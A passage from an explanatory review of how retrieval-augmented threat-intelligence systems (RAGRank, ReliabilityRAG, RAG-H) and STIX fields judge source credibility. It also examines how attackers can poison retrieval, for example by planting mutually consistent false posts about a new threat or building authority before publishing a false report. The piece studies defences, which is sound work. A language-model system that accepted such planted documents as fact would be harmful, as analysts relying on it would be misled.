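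"Unknown" was the right answer here, and it gives an analyst a reason to keep looking, whereas "benign" might lead them to close the alert. But if an honest researcher had discovered the domain and published a warning on a new blog, the same lack of links and unknown author would also have given that warning a score of about 0.05, and "unknown" would have been a failure. Declining to answer therefore protects well against false reassurance but can suppress a true alarm. A team could send low-authority warnings to an analyst and ignore low-authority reassurances, although attackers could then waste the analyst's time with false warnings.

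These tests did not include attacks on the ranking itself. Jia and colleagues list such attacks as future work and give the example of someone who builds up authority by publishing accurate reports for a long time, then publishes a false one.

### Why corroboration fails for new threats

While RAGRank looks for support from other reports, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions. A language model answers the question from each retrieved document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

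They proved that this usually removes every false document if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the second model rarely makes a mistake. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. If the second model is perfect, the result holds as long as the attacker controls less than half of the documents. Shen and colleagues write that a robust and accurate defence is impossible without some such limit.

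These conditions do not hold for a new threat. If one honest researcher has written about GreyHeron's new domain and the attacker has published two posts that agree with each other, the attacker's posts form the largest consistent group. If the attacker's post is the only one, nothing contradicts it. Jia and colleagues also point out that a search about an emerging threat may find far fewer than *k* relevant passages, which leaves room for planted ones. An agent that compares several sources has the same weakness.

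Waiting for a second source gives up some of the lead time that makes open sources useful. The wait is less useful when the second source copies the first, as happened with antivirus verdicts. In RAGRank, a copy may even look like strong support, because a text that repeats a discussion continues it more closely than most other texts do.

Suppose 100 first reports arrive in a month, 90 true and ten false. None has an incoming link, so they all have the same authority and no threshold can separate the true from the false. Their authors' track records would help. If 60 of the true reports and one of the false ones come from authors with a good record, a team that accepts only those 61 cuts the share of false reports from 10% to under 2%, but it also rejects 30 true reports along with the other nine false ones.

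Jia and colleagues did not measure this loss, but measuring it would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a dated collection, choose the reports that were first to describe a real threat, and rebuild the ranking as it stood on the day each appeared. They would count how many reached the language model that day and how long the others took. The Windows flaw that a Twitter user published before its official disclosure in 2018 would be a good case to include.

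The closest evidence comes from *RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026), which combines RAGRank's two-pass search with signature checks, a reputation score for each source and a rule that the system should decline to answer when the evidence is weak. Poisoned documents made up 30% of the 300-document collection, but without the defences they were three of the five documents retrieved for a typical question. With the defences, they were two of the five.

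Even when the collection contained no poison, the defended system gave fewer correct answers than the ordinary one because it often declined to answer or passed the question to an analyst. Poisoning also reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary system's. Ceraku counts a refusal as wrong but considers it safer than a misleading answer, which is reasonable if an analyst has time to take over. The test questions came from documents in the collection, so many of these refusals probably withheld correct information that the collection contained.

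### Signatures and confidence values

Teams that share intelligence in a standard format could use the credibility information included in that format instead of inferring credibility themselves. STIX, for example, has fields for each object's creator and for confidence, which OASIS (2025) defines as a number from 0 to 100 that expresses how sure the creator is that its own data is correct. Honest analysts can use this number to mark tentative findings, but an attacker can also enter 100 for fake data.

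The creator field is optional, so creators who want to stay anonymous may leave it out. An organisation that passes on another's object unchanged must keep the original creator's identity. If it changes anything, it must create a new object and should link it to the old one. If everyone follows these rules, recipients would get much of the provenance that Mitra and colleagues wanted. But the creator field itself does not stop a forger from entering another company's identity.

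A digital signature lets recipients check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message's exact contents, and recipients check the code with a matching public key. If anyone alters the message or signs it with a different key, the check fails. In OASIS's *“Signature” of STIX Objects* (2018), an exchange on a mailing list for users of the standard, a participant in its development called the lack of signatures a known issue. STIX objects usually travel as JSON, a text format in which the same data can appear in a different order or with different spacing, and either change would invalidate a signature. A working group had adopted the core of a proposal for signatures by March 2022, according to a message in OASIS's *STIX WG*. The 2025 text of STIX 2.1 still doesn't include a signature in its list of common fields.

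Recipients also have to confirm whose key they are using. According to the 2022 message, they must do this through a separate channel, since an attacker could supply a key along with the forged report. Large vendors can arrange this with their customers, but the researcher who discovered GreyHeron may have no such arrangement. A valid signature would then show only that the same unknown person signed all her posts.

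Confidence values can encode a preference for corroborated reports. STIX includes a conversion to these values from the Admiralty code, a grading scheme that intelligence services use. Dogesec, a developer of threat-intelligence tools, sets out a version in which "confirmed by other sources" becomes a confidence of 90 and "probably true" becomes 70. Information whose truth nobody can judge yet gets no confidence value. A first report may well fall into this category, and a recipient that accepts only indicators with a confidence of at least 50 would then discard it.

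None of these fields would have prevented the dispute over MeetingTV's domain. Koi wrote the report, so a signature would have been valid. Koi was a security company with customers and a record of research, and nothing suggests that it doubted the claim when it published the report. A recipient could have confirmed all of this within seconds and still blocked the domain.
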